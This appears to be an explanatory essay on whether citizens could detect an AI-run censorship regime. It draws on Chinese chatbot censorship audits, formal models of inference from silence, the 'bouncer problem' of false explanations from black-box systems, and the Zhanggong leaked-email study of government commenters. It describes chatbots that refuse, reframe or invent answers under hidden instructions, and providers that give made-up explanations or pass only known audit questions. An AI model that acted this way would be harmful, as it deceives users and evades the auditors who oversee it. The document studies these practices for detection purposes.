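# Could an AI-run information control regime be detected from inside it?

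## What AI-run information control means, and what it would take to detect it

An information control regime is an organised effort by those in power to shape what a population can find out, say and believe. Governments have long run such regimes through censors, state newspapers and police. In an AI-run version, software would carry out most of this control. It would decide what each person can read and what answers they get to their questions, and so what they learn. This control is personalised, because what the system withholds, adds or rewords depends on who is asking. Parts of it already exist. China has a large, closely studied system of online censorship, which Chinese rules now extend to chatbots.

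Detecting such a regime from inside means finding evidence of control while relying mainly on channels the regime runs, such as its search engines, news sites and chatbots. This is difficult because people rarely notice the absence of information they have never seen, and the regime controls the tools they would use to check on it.

### Fear, friction and flooding

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the political scientist Margaret Roberts. Her study of the Chinese internet, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014), distinguished three ways of keeping information from people.

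Fear works through threats that lead people to avoid a topic, as they might have done after reading in 2013 that police had detained a middle-school pupil for accusing officers of complicity in a death at a karaoke bar. Threats deter only people who know what the authorities have forbidden, so each one draws attention to the topic it is meant to hide and reveals who is hiding it.

Friction means making information slower or harder to reach without forbidding it. Roberts's leading case is Google, which in March 2010 stopped filtering its results for Chinese users and began redirecting them to its uncensored Hong Kong site. The government blocked that site and slowed Google's other services, at one point letting through only about a quarter of requests to Gmail. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost 25% in 2010 to 3% in 2013. Some of that loss may have had commercial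 causes, since Google was already struggling against its Chinese rival Baidu. Roberts's interviews with users are more informative. Most of the young people she interviewed in the summer of 2010 who had used Gmail had moved to Chinese providers, and many of them took the slow service for a technical fault, not knowing that the government was behind it. A minority did know, and some of those kept using Google as a small act of defiance.

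Flooding means adding large amounts of other material to crowd out unwanted information. Roberts found an example in the Chinese government's propaganda manuals. A local government that wanted to build a controversial chemical plant contacted as many newspapers as it could, supplied them with studies that played down the environmental damage, and hired sympathetic experts to post in online forums. Opponents could still speak, but most readers had already seen the official case.

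In the interview *Molly Roberts on Censored* (Chen, 2020), Roberts described the gentler methods as a "tax on information". Most people are busy and not very interested in politics, so a small inconvenience is enough to stop them. The tax works less well in a crisis, when people have a strong reason to keep looking. It is also deniable, which is the main obstacle for anyone trying to detect control. Friction and flooding produce slow pages, poor search results and a great deal of dull news, all of which also occur innocently.

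### Why rulers leave so much uncensored

The presence of criticism does not reliably show that a society is free, because even a controlling government has reason to allow some of it. A central government cannot watch every local official, and if nobody dares to complain, it will not learn which of them are corrupt or incompetent.

Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, put this reasoning into a formal model. Journalists help the regime by exposing lower officials. But if they expose too many, discontented readers learn how widespread their grievance is, and a revolt starts to look feasible. Under some conditions, the regime does best by permitting investigative reporting up to a limit and adjusting that limit to the level of social tension. Below the limit, the number of reported scandals is a fair guide to the actual number. Once reporting reaches the limit, readers know only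 that there are at least that many scandals, and they may not know that a limit exists. A newspaper can therefore be full of local corruption stories and still be strictly controlled.

Rulers fear coordination more than complaint. Researchers call a message's capacity to help people gather or act together, whether for or against the government, its collective-action potential. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, found that Chinese censors cared more about this potential than about harsh criticism of the state.

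The reason is common knowledge, the game theorists' term for what everyone knows, knows that others know, and so on. The psychologist Steven Pinker illustrates it with a Soviet joke in *Why Authoritarians Fear Common Knowledge*. A man hands out leaflets in a Moscow railway station, and the KGB arrests him and finds that the sheets are blank. When they ask what this means, he says there is no need to write anything because it is so obvious. The passers-by already knew that the system was failing, but they couldn't be sure that the others knew it too. People often need that assurance before they will take a risk together.

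Some experimental evidence suggests that the difference between private and common knowledge matters in practice. Kumar's *How Media Influence Social Norms* summarises a 2013 field experiment by the political scientist Eric Arias in a small Mexican community. Arias and a local organisation produced a radio soap opera that condemned violence against women. Some residents heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting, while others received it privately on a CD. Those invited to the meeting became more likely than the CD listeners to think that their neighbours disapproved of such violence, and more likely to sign a petition. Arias detected no difference between the CD listeners and people who had received nothing. The study covered only one village and one subject, and terrain rather than random assignment determined who lived within earshot of the loudspeaker. Still, the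 finding bears on any system that addresses people one at a time, including chatbots, because someone reading a chatbot's answer, like someone listening to the CD, gets no sign of what the neighbours have heard.

### From deleting posts to generating answers

The Chinese state censors mostly by making companies responsible for what appears on their platforms and punishing those that fail to control it. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes how the government extended this arrangement to chatbots. Its Interim Measures of 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator before launch. By November 2025, 611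 generative AI services had completed the registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

The legal arrangement is familiar, but it controls something different. A social media platform decides whether a user's post may stay up, whereas a chatbot's developer decides what the system will write. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers can find and count deleted posts by saving copies while they are public and checking later which have gone, but a chatbot's refusal is visible only to the person who asked. Chatbot restrictions also affect tasks that platform censors never controlled, such as drafting a letter, translating a leaflet or planning a meeting.

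Reframing, where the chatbot answers with a slanted account, doesn't alert the user that something is off limits the way a refusal would. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, lists the omission of key terms and vague or evasive wording among the usual forms of chatbot censorship. The account can even be made up. When Pan and Xu asked one Chinese model about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, it replied that he was a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Anyone who had heard of Liu would see that this was wrong, but the restriction is presumably meant for people who hadn't, and they would have no reason to ask again.

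Some evidence suggests that AI censorship is shifting from refusals to official framing, which is harder to notice. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested four successive generations of one Chinese model family and found that refusals became rarer while official framing became more common. The models also differed in size and, in one case, in basic design, so the trend may not come from a decision to hide censorship better. Either way, users see fewer refusals, which are the clearest warning sign.

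### Where a restriction can sit in a chatbot

A chatbot is a language model wrapped in other software, and restrictions can be added at several points. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) plainly describes the parts.

Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that hold a compressed and imperfect record of that writing. The model is unlikely to supply information that the collection leaves out. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have largely removed accounts of protests from the Chinese-language internet, so a developer who trains on that material inherits the gap even without intending to.

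The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on sample answers and on human judgements of which answers are better. This teaches the model to be polite and to decline requests for dangerous help, and a developer can use the same procedure to teach it to avoid a political topic. Lin argues that fine-tuning alters the weights that hold the model's knowledge, and that the model had no neutral core to begin with, so the common picture of fine-tuning as a mask over a neutral core is mistaken.

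Other restrictions can be outside the model's weights. A system prompt is a set of instructions from the chatbot's operator that the software places before the user's words, normally out of the user's sight. Operators can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. The software may also keep a profile of each user and give the model parts of it with each question. Companies use such profiles to make assistants more helpful, but a regime could use them to give a teacher and a soldier different accounts of the same event. Separate programs called filters can also inspect the question before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user.

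One product may combine several of these. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Some of its censorship is in the weights and is copied with them. Some also comes from filters on the company's servers, which interrupt or overwrite answers in the official app on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Researchers could separate the two by running the model without the app, and some have since retrained or edited it to answer questions it used to refuse. If a developer keeps a model's weights private, outsiders cannot separate the two. They see only the final answer, so they cannot tell whether a hidden instruction (a goal or rule that users are not told about) came from training or from a recently changed prompt.

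### Who is looking, and what there is to find

Whether a regime can be detected depends on the observer's position. A citizen who has only controlled channels, like the Gmail users who put up with slow pages and then switched, can notice delays, refusals and odd gaps. They can also ask the same question in different ways, but they have no independent source to check the answers against.

A citizen is much better placed to detect information control with even one outside reference, meaning a source the regime does not control, to compare with what they see inside. In Beijing, American readings of the city's air served this purpose. According to Roberts, the government published falsified figures and blocked access to the American ones, but neither step worked in the end because other groups could measure the air and residents could see it. Air is a favourable case, though. Roberts contrasts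 it with corruption among top leaders, where outsiders cannot collect the facts and may not know what to look for. A single reference also exposes only the subjects it covers, so honest weather reports would not reveal how a regime treats strikes.

The third observer is a worker inside the apparatus. Roberts told Chen that social media companies employ most of the censors and that the government tells these employees what to remove. They see rules and orders that citizens don't, although each may know only part of them. Global Voices, a news site that covers online censorship, reported in July 2025 that China's opinion-monitoring industry employed tens of thousands of people and that language models were beginning to take over their work. A regime run mostly by software would need fewer people who know the rules and could reveal them.

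Observers may also want to know different things. They may want to know whether control exists at all, which requires ruling out innocent causes such as a technical fault or a model's ignorance. They may want to know which subjects and people it covers, and by what means. Or they may want to know who directs it. The methods in the following sections are judged by which of these observers could use them and by whether they establish that control exists, what it covers or who directs it.

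Evidence can support some of these findings without supporting the others. China's 2023 Measures are public, and they establish that restrictions exist and that the state requires them. But their ban on harming the nation's image doesn't specify which questions a chatbot will avoid. A leaked dataset described by Global Voices gave a detailed picture of what was covered, with 133,000 items for teaching a language model to sort sensitive content into 38 categories, but nobody could say where the dataset came from.

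Direction is usually the hardest of the three to establish. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refuse political requests far more often when they concern China than when the same requests concern another country. That is good evidence of a restriction and of part of its scope, but it doesn't show whether the developers were following orders or being cautious under vague rules, or whether the pattern came from the training data or from safety training aimed at other harms. Similarly, Pan and Xu present government regulation as a likely but unproven cause of the censorship they measured. A citizen who catches a chatbot in a falsehood about a protest would face the same uncertainty with far less evidence.

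## Theory: what one person can infer from silence and from their own answers

A citizen who has only the regime's channels can still draw evidence from missing news and from the system's answers to their own questions. Political scientists and economists have modelled what a careful reasoner could learn from missing news. Computer scientists have studied the answers and proved that the person who hears them cannot detect some lies.

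### What silence reveals about a ruler

*State Censorship* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt, 2015) models a citizen deciding whether to revolt, and a ruler who can censor the media. With some probability, the media uncover an event that shows how good or bad life under the regime is. The ruler sees whatever they uncover and can pay to suppress the report. A citizen who hears nothing can't tell whether the ruler blocked a report or the media had nothing to report.

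But the citizen knows the ruler's incentives and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A ruler would suppress bad news and let good news through, so silence makes the citizen think somewhat worse of the regime. The ruler still gains by suppressing the worst reports, because the citizen allows for the chance that there was nothing to find. The ruler therefore suppresses every report worse than a certain threshold and permits the rest.

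Even if censorship cost nothing, the ruler would release mildly bad news, because citizens who heard nothing would imagine something worse. The more events the media uncover, the worse news must be before the ruler suppresses it. If news follows a bell curve and censorship is free, the model's equations imply that the ruler suppresses news more than about half a standard deviation below average when the media uncover 70% of events, and more than about nine-tenths of a standard deviation below when they uncover 90%. Where censorship does have a cost, Shadmehr and Bernhardt show that rulers would benefit from committing to censor slightly less than they otherwise would, since citizens would then read less into silence. But if the ruler suppresses all news, good and bad, citizens can infer nothing about events from silence.

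Guriev and Treisman (2015), in *How Modern Dictators Survive*, start from different assumptions, and in their model silence improves the ruler's reputation. The ruler is either competent or incompetent. A small informed elite knows which, while the public has to judge from its living standards, propaganda and whatever the elite says in independent media. The elite can expose an incompetent ruler but can't convincingly smear a competent one. When the public hears no criticism, the ruler may be competent, the censors may have blocked the criticism, or the ruler may have bought off the critics.

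In this model, citizens always observe silence under a competent ruler but only sometimes under an incompetent one, so silence is evidence of competence. Suppose that half of all rulers are competent and that censorship has a 60% chance of keeping criticism of an incompetent one from the public. Leaving other signals aside, silence then raises the probability that the ruler is competent from 50% to 62.5%. Citizens who draw this inference have reasoned correctly but may still be wrong about their ruler. A later article, *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2018), describes the public as believing "rationally but incorrectly" in its leaders.

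In their model, the public has one clue to information control that a ruler can't easily remove. Censorship, propaganda and bribes use money that could have gone to the population, so they lower living standards. But people can't see national income or the censorship budget, and a recession would lower their living standards too. If software made censorship cheap, the clue would be even weaker.

Silence can also mislead people about protest. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) models a regime that sometimes faces organised activists and can make concessions, repress them openly or repress them in secret. The public never hears of activists if none have organised, but if some have, it hears nothing only when the regime represses them in secret. Silence therefore leads the public to think organised opposition is less likely. This would make a discontented citizen feel more alone, which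 helps the regime.

These models imply opposite inferences from silence because they differ in what the missing report might have contained. Silence is a bad sign in Shadmehr and Bernhardt's model, where the media could have reported good news, but a good sign in Guriev and Treisman's, where the elite has only criticism to offer. Citizens therefore need to know what free media would have reported before they can tell how to interpret silence.

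In *Government Control of the Media*, Gehlbach and Sonin (2008) ask how much a government can slant the news before people stop watching. In their model, citizens must decide whether to do something the government wants, such as joining a rally, that benefits them only if conditions are good. The government reports good conditions truthfully and chooses how often to claim that conditions are good when they are bad. If it always claimed they were good, the news would be worthless and nobody would watch.

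Suppose conditions are good 30% of the time, and taking part when they are returns three times its cost. A government that cared only about mobilising people would announce good conditions in about 21% of bad periods. Viewers who heard the announcement would correctly put the chance of good conditions at two in three and take part.

Citizens can make this correction only because, in the model, they can all observe the editorial policy. Gehlbach and Sonin defend that assumption mainly for broadcasting, where viewers can compare presenters and notice when a channel replaces one. They also mention a Kremlin-controlled radio station that told its journalists to make half of their stories about Russia positive. Regular listeners might notice such a quota, since they all hear the same programmes. But if software wrote a separate bulletin for each listener, listeners would have no common editorial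 line to observe.

### From silence to the existence of control

The rational citizens in these models already know that the ruler can manipulate the news. Someone who is unsure whether control exists has a harder problem, which a small calculation can illustrate.

Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that the media are controlled. They believe that a critical report would appear in a given month with probability 0.8 if the media were free and 0.2 if they were controlled. A month without a report is therefore four times as likely under controlled media (0.8) as under free media (0.2). If such a month passes, Bayes' rule multiplies the original odds of control, 1 to 9, by this likelihood ratio of 4, which gives 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%.

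One silent month has tripled the person's suspicion. Two more would raise it to about 88% if the months were independent evidence. They might not be, since a single innocent cause, such as the closure of the only investigative newspaper, could explain all three.

The regime can defeat this reasoning by publishing harmless criticism at the rate expected of free media. A critical report then has a probability of 0.8 under either free or controlled media, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the person's belief stays at 10% whether or not a report appears. In Lorentzen's model, rulers also have other reasons to permit such stories.

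A more discerning reader might ignore complaints about potholes and wait for reports on the top leadership. This recovers some evidence about whether the media are controlled, but serious reports of this kind are rare even where the media are free. Suppose free media published one in 10% of months and controlled media never did. A reader who started with a 10% suspicion of control would raise it to only 11% after a silent month, and to 28% after a full year of silence.

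The calculation also depends on the 0.8 base rate of critical reports under free media. If the true rate were 0.3, silence would be common under free media too, so it would be only weak evidence of control.

| What the person assumes | Chance of a silent month if media are free | Chance of a silent month if media are controlled | Belief in control after one silent month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control suppresses most criticism | 20% | 80% | 31% |
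| The regime supplies harmless criticism at the free rate | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Critical reports are uncommon even in free media | 70% | 80% | 11% |
| Only serious reports count, and control stops them all | 90% | 100% | 11% |

Someone could learn the base rate by living in a freer country or remembering a freer period, but a person who grew up under the regime has seen only the controlled rate and may think it is normal. The regime can also affect their estimate directly, for example by depicting foreign newspapers as equally dull. So the estimate they need to interpret silence comes partly from the regime they suspect.

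*Can Self-Censorship in News Media be Detected Algorithmically?* (2016) describes a method, tried in Latin America, that obtains a base rate from outside the press by using social media to detect events missing from domestic news. One of the cases it lists coincided with the removal of the Colombian news channel NTN24 from the air for showing anti-government demonstrations. The method works only while social media are freer than the newspapers. If the same regime ran both, an event could disappear from both, and the comparison would miss it.

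Even where an outside reference is available, the people who most need it may trust the regime too much to consult it. *Segment and Rule* (Heo and Zerbini, 2026) models a regime that decides how hard its firewall is to bypass. When bypassing it is easy, the regime's opponents read independent reporting and comply if that reporting favours the regime, while its supporters keep to state propaganda. The regime gets more compliance this way than it could through complete censorship. A usable route to foreign news therefore does not rule out deliberate control.

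All of this assumes that people correct for manipulation. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) assumes that they don't. In its model, the regime and the opposition both distort the information citizens receive, and citizens treat it as the truth plus random error. This assumption keeps the mathematics manageable, but the paper also defends it as a description of people who lack the time or the will to question every claim. Such citizens would learn nothing about control from silence, however long it lasted. Surveys and experiments could test which assumption fits real people better.

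### The bouncer problem

People can also examine how the system treats them personally. A chatbot that refuses a request may give a false reason. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare such false explanations to those of a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. He can't legally give that reason, so he tells them they have the wrong shoes.

In the formal version, a program on a distant server receives a set of facts about a person and answers yes or no. Some of the facts are legitimate features, which the provider is willing to admit using. The others are hidden features, which it wants to conceal. Le Merrer and Trédan write the first group as *x<sub>l</sub>* and the second as *x<sub>d</sub>*. A decision rule *C* is legitimate if changing the hidden features never changes the decision:

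*C*(*x<sub>l</sub>*, *x<sub>d</sub>*) = *C*(*x<sub>l</sub>*, *x<sub>d</sub>*′) for every *x<sub>l</sub>* and every pair of values *x<sub>d</sub>* and *x<sub>d</sub>*′.

The user can't look inside the program but receives an explanation with each decision. The set-up is generous to the user, who can check that the explanation is true of them and fits the decision. For example, if a bouncer turned away someone in black shoes for wearing white ones, that person would know the explanation was false. However, the user can't check whether the program applies the same rule to everyone else.

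To deceive the user, the provider first makes the real decision using the hidden features. It then invents a second rule that uses only legitimate features and gives the same answer in this case, and it explains that rule to the user. Such a rule always exists. If the user was refused, the crudest rule would refuse anyone with exactly the same legitimate features and admit everyone else.

Plenty of more plausible rules exist too. For any single decision, exactly half of all possible legitimate rules agree with it. Reversing every answer of a rule that agrees produces a rule that disagrees, and reversing the answers again recovers the original, so the two groups are the same size. A user with one decision and one explanation therefore cannot tell an honest provider from a dishonest one, however closely they read the explanation.

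Comparing different cases can expose the deception. If hidden features affect the decisions, there must be at least two possible people who have the same legitimate features but get different answers. Le Merrer and Trédan call them an incoherent pair. Without such a pair, the hidden features would never change a decision, and the rule would meet the definition of a legitimate one. Finding a single pair proves that the provider is using something it has not disclosed.

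They illustrate this with a club that decides whom to admit based on disguises, pink socks and age, but wants to conceal that it considers age. It admits people in disguise only if they are under 60. The bouncer turns away a disguised 62-year-old, explaining that the club doesn't let in people in disguise. He admits a disguised 49-year-old and says that disguises are allowed. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, but the two customers would notice the contradiction if they compared them.

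The definition also implies that people who can't change or disguise their own hidden features can never expose a careful liar from decisions about themselves, no matter how many they collect. For someone who is 62, the club's real rule depends only on disguises and socks, which makes it identical to some legitimate rule. The customer could return every night in different clothes without finding an incoherent pair, provided that the bouncer kept his explanations consistent.

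### How often contradictions turn up

Users have a better chance if they can submit altered details about themselves. Le Merrer and Trédan tested this on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 features and labels each a good or bad credit risk. They trained 30 small neural networks to predict the label, which were about 77% accurate on average. They treated four features as hidden: employment, age, being a foreigner, and a combined category for sex and personal status. For each network, they set aside 50 customers and gave each one the hidden features of the other 49 in turn, producing 2,450 altered profiles.

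Swapping all four hidden features changed the decision in only 4.25% of cases on average. Changing one at a time had less effect: 2.27% for being a foreigner, 1.86% for employment, 1.40% for age and 0.27% for sex and status. Le Merrer and Trédan estimate that a user who wanted to be 99% confident that no contradictions existed would have to test 160 pairs for all four features together, and 2,555 for sex and status alone. If the tests were independent, their average rates would imply about 106 and 1,700. Even the smaller numbers would be a lot of work for one person, and the provider could prevent the testing by limiting the number of requests.

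Filling in a hidden feature at random led to contradictions more often, in about 8% of cases. But this created some unnatural profiles, which a provider might recognise as tests.

These percentages come from ordinary credit models on a small dataset, so they don't predict how often a censor would contradict itself. The chance of detection depends on how strongly the hidden features affect the decisions. If a club admitted all men and no women, the first man and woman to compare their results would expose it. A system that altered a few answers for a few people would be much harder to catch. Modern services also use many more features than the credit data contain, and Le Merrer and Trédan cite up to 893 features for advertising on Facebook.

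The proof shows that users with different hidden features can pool their experiences to find contradictions that none of them could find alone. But without coordination, many would report the same cases and leave others untested, so covering *n* possible cases would take on the order of *n* log *n* reports. Participants would also have to reveal the personal details that might explain their treatment. For bank customers these could be savings or employment, but under an authoritarian regime they might include religion or contact with dissidents, which people have good reason not to disclose.

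Asking the system for better explanations wouldn't solve the problem. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that standard methods for explaining a program's decisions let the provider choose among many explanations and pick a convenient one without detection. Users can at best check whether the explanation is consistent with the decision. Testing the decisions directly usually works better.

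Such tests have limits too. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) points out that testers who see only inputs and outputs can't study a system's components separately, and that a developer who knows the test questions can correct only the answers to those questions. Le Merrer and Trédan, interviewed by Kayser-Bril for *“Explainable AI” doesn’t work for online services* (2019), gave the similar example of Volkswagen, which had programmed cars to behave differently during pollution tests. They recommended inspecting algorithms partly on the provider's premises, as food inspectors visit restaurant kitchens. A citizen under an information control regime has no independent inspector who could do this.

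### From yes or no to free text

The result about single decisions also applies to chatbots. If a chatbot says it has no information about a protest, it may be following a hidden instruction, or its training data may never have mentioned the event. If the user asks why, they get another answer they can't check.

The result about contradictions applies only partly here, because it concerns treatment that varies with hidden features. A chatbot that gives everyone the same false account of a massacre counts as legitimate under Le Merrer and Trédan's definition, because its answer doesn't depend on who asks. Comparing users' answers can therefore reveal personalised control but not a lie told to everyone. Detecting such a lie requires an outside reference or evidence from within the apparatus.

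Contradictions between two texts are also harder to identify. A bouncer can't both admit and refuse the same person, but two summaries of a protest can differ while both are true. One might mention that police killed three people while the other describes only the traffic disruption. Le Merrer and Trédan acknowledge this limit for recommendation systems, where recommending one item doesn't rule out recommending another. With free text, somebody has to decide whether a difference in content or emphasis amounts to different treatment.

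The proof assumes that a rule always gives the same answer to the same input, but chatbots commonly choose their words with some randomness and may answer the same question differently each time. A single pair of differing answers therefore doesn't prove that a chatbot treats two users differently. The difference between their answers has to exceed the noise floor, which is the variation between answers to identical requests from identical users, and measuring that takes repeated trials. Answers may also depend on the exact wording of the question, earlier conversations or a recent update, so two people who believe they ran the same test may not have.

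A lone user can learn some things from free-text answers that a yes or no wouldn't reveal. If a chatbot declines to discuss a Chinese protest because it "doesn't discuss politics", but then readily discusses a French one, the user knows the stated reason was false without having changed their identity or consulted anyone. Liu and colleagues measured this kind of contrast between questions about China and questions about other countries. But a careful operator could avoid exposure by supplying a narrower excuse, such as a lack of reliable sources on that particular event, which the user couldn't refute from inside.

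A long answer also contains names, dates and causal claims that may conflict with one another or with something the user remembers, so inventing details is risky for the regime. Omitting facts is safer, because an account that leaves out the deaths at a protest can be accurate in every sentence.

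## Leaked records and software that gives itself away

Someone who can't refute a regime's answers by reasoning may still learn the truth if the regime's internal records leak. The best-studied example comes from China, where many people had long suspected the government of secretly ordering social media comments that looked like the opinions of ordinary citizens. People called the supposed writers the "50c party", after a rumour that they earned 50 Chinese cents (about eight US cents) per comment. Some estimates put their number at two million.

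### What people believed before the leak

*How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) reviews what journalists, scholars and social media users believed about these commenters. Nearly all of them thought, as King, Pan and Roberts once had, that the commenters started arguments, defending the government, attacking its critics and taunting foreign countries.

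To measure what users believed, the researchers gathered 9,911 posts that mentioned the 50c party and traced 128 posts by people other users had accused of belonging to it. Of the accused posts, 65% argued about controversial issues or taunted other countries. Only 5% were cheerleading, a category that covers patriotic slogans, thanks to revolutionary heroes and general encouragement. The few accused people the researchers could identify were unlikely government commenters. They included a former chief economist of the World Bank, a comedian, and a blogger who criticised the Chinese government on a website hosted abroad.

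Statistical searches had done no better. In 2015, Xiaofeng Yang, Qian Yang and Christo Wilson searched Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and reported no evidence of large-scale government commenting. They noted that they had no ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which posts the government had ordered. Without confirmed examples, they couldn't know what to look for or whether their method would detect government posts.

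### The emails from Zhanggong

In December 2014, an anonymous blogger published two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. Government commenters had been sending copies of their posts to the office to claim credit for finishing their assignments. Journalists quoted a few examples, but the archive was a jumble of screenshots, spreadsheets and presentations, and nobody had analysed it systematically. King and colleagues identified 2,341 emails, of which 1,208 contained the text of posts, and extracted 43,757 known government posts.

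More than 200 government offices, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court, had contributed 99.3% of the posts. The rumour that commenters were paid 50 cents per post turned out to be wrong. The researchers found no sign of any fee per post and guessed that commenting was part of the employees' normal duties. They also looked for automated posting and concluded that people had written the posts.

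The researchers estimated that about 80% of the full set of leaked posts was cheerleading and another 14% was uncontroversial praise or suggestions, such as thanks for a housing programme. Typical posts honoured revolutionary martyrs or declared love for China. In a random sample of 200 posts, the researchers found none that argued or taunted foreign countries, so the common belief about content was also wrong.

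The posts came in bursts, several of them at times when officials might fear a protest. The largest burst, of more than 18,000 posts, praised veterans and martyrs around the 2013 tomb-sweeping festival, a day that has drawn attention to the people killed in the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. After riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the office sent an email at 5:30 p.m. highlighting three popular posts about Xinjiang. By 8 p.m. it had told the city government that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development and the "China Dream", a slogan of President Xi Jinping.

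King and colleagues call this strategic distraction. Changing the subject can end an argument that replying to a critic tends to prolong. In their view, the regime tolerates people knowing that others share their grievances, which are plentiful anyway. It intervenes, as it does with censorship, when people might learn that others are gathering or about to act.

The emails support this interpretation without proving it. They contain instructions to "promote unity and stability through positive publicity" and to guide opinion during emergencies, but no explanation of the reasoning. Officials might instead have written patriotic slogans out of habit, because nobody rewarded them for anything more persuasive. The bursts of posts after riots count against that explanation, though other bursts marked party meetings and the anniversary of a subsidy, which officials would probably have celebrated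 anyway. The researchers did not measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

### From one district to the whole country

Zhanggong might have been unusual, and its commenters might have reported only their blandest work. To check the second possibility, King and colleagues found 498 Weibo accounts named in the emails and downloaded all 167,977 posts on them. Cheerleading made up 51% of these, a lower share than in the reported posts. Only 6% were arguments, so the commenters were not secretly spending their time on debate.

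To find commenters elsewhere, the researchers needed a method that didn't depend on leaked emails. Some of the known accounts contained almost nothing but government posts and advertisements. The researchers found they could identify such accounts by looking for those that had commented on or forwarded a post from the local government's Weibo page and had no more than ten followers. In Zhanggong, these two criteria produced 1,031 accounts, 829 of which didn't appear in the emails. The team then applied the criteria to 100 randomly chosen counties across China. About 64% of the posts on the resulting accounts were cheerleading, and about 8% argued or taunted.

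However, these accounts could have belonged to ordinary people who liked the government and had few followers. To check, the researchers posed as ordinary citizens and sent the account holders private messages. Each message praised a comment as inspiring and asked if its author had experience of "public opinion guidance management" or online commenting, which are the government's terms for the work. The researchers sent the same question to known commenters from the emails and to a random sample of Weibo users who had more than ten followers and didn't interact with government accounts.

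Among the suspected commenters who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of known commenters and 19% of the random sample. Since many people known to have done the work didn't admit it, the 41% of suspects who didn't say yes weren't necessarily misidentified. If half of the suspects had been ordinary users, we would expect only about 38% to say yes. The result therefore supports the researchers' method, although only 6.5% of those contacted replied. To protect the people involved, the researchers didn't publish the number of respondents, so readers can't calculate how many ordinary users might still be among the suspects.

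The estimate of the operation's size rests on a chain of assumptions:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked posts over one year | Counted directly | 30,215 |
| All government posts in Zhanggong | Multiply by 1,031 accounts found ÷ 202 such accounts in the emails | 154,216 |
| Posts per internet user in Zhanggong | Divide by 62% of 468,461 residents | 0.531 |
| Government posts in Jiangxi province | Apply that rate to the province's urban and rural internet users | 10.65 million |
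| Government posts in China | Divide by 14.68 million users in Jiangxi, then multiply by 617.58 million in China | 448 million |

The last two steps are inconsistent. The Jiangxi total implies about 20 million internet users in the province, but the next step divides by 14.68 million. Using 20 million in both places would give a national total of about 328 million. A larger uncertainty is whether one district's posting rate holds for the country. The figure of 448 million is therefore best read as "hundreds of millions". The researchers set out their assumptions so that others could adjust them.

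About 212 million of the estimated posts went to commercial platforms, where they made up about one in 380 of the roughly 80 billion posts a year. The study's own figure of one in 178 appears to include posts on government websites. At either rate, someone scrolling through Weibo would have had little chance of noticing the operation from the overall mix of posts, although the bursts were more concentrated.

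The emails also did not show who was ultimately in charge, because the district office's instructions could have originated higher up. The best evidence of central direction is when new accounts were created. In February 2014, Xi led a meeting at which he called for better "public opinion guidance" online. That month, commenters in Zhanggong created 156 new accounts, compared with an average of 7.7 a month. Suspected commenters in other counties also opened far more accounts than usual over the following two months.

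After a reporter obtained an early draft of the study and thousands of news outlets covered it, the Chinese government gave something close to a reply. *Global Times*, a newspaper published by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, ran an editorial, only in Chinese, that summarised the findings, argued that public opinion guidance was necessary, and complained about the foreign coverage. The editorial's only objection to the research was an implied one, that the team had confused official commenters with unauthorised groups.

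King and colleagues treat this as tacit confirmation. It is weaker than an admission, since the editorial was not an official statement and a newspaper can leave a finding unchallenged without endorsing it. King and colleagues themselves describe declining to argue as the government's strategy. The editorial also said that Chinese society generally agreed on the need for such guidance. Among comments that expressed an opinion, the researchers found that 82% on the newspaper's own site supported the system, but only 30% on Weibo did.

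### The regimes that nobody has exposed

If the emails from Zhanggong's office had not leaked, the standard account might still be that government commenters start arguments, and the only systematic search of Weibo would still have found nothing. Failure to find control from inside is therefore weak evidence that none exists, especially when the searchers have no confirmed example to test their methods on.

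Researchers' experience makes detection look easier than it is. They can study an information control regime only after someone has discovered it, so their cases come disproportionately from regimes that hide badly. Suppose there were 100 secret programmes, half of them careless and half careful, and that 40% of the careless ones and 2% of the careful ones leaked within a decade. Researchers would learn of 20 careless programmes and one careful one. The other 79 would still be secret, and researchers could not infer their number from the 21 known cases. They might wrongly conclude that such programmes are usually careless and eventually come to light.

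The same problem affects the search for commenters outside Zhanggong. The two rules find accounts that resemble the leaked ones. They would have missed a county whose commenters built up large followings and avoided government pages, and other agencies that worked differently. King and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that the security services and the Communist Youth League may also fabricate posts.

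### What automated systems have exposed

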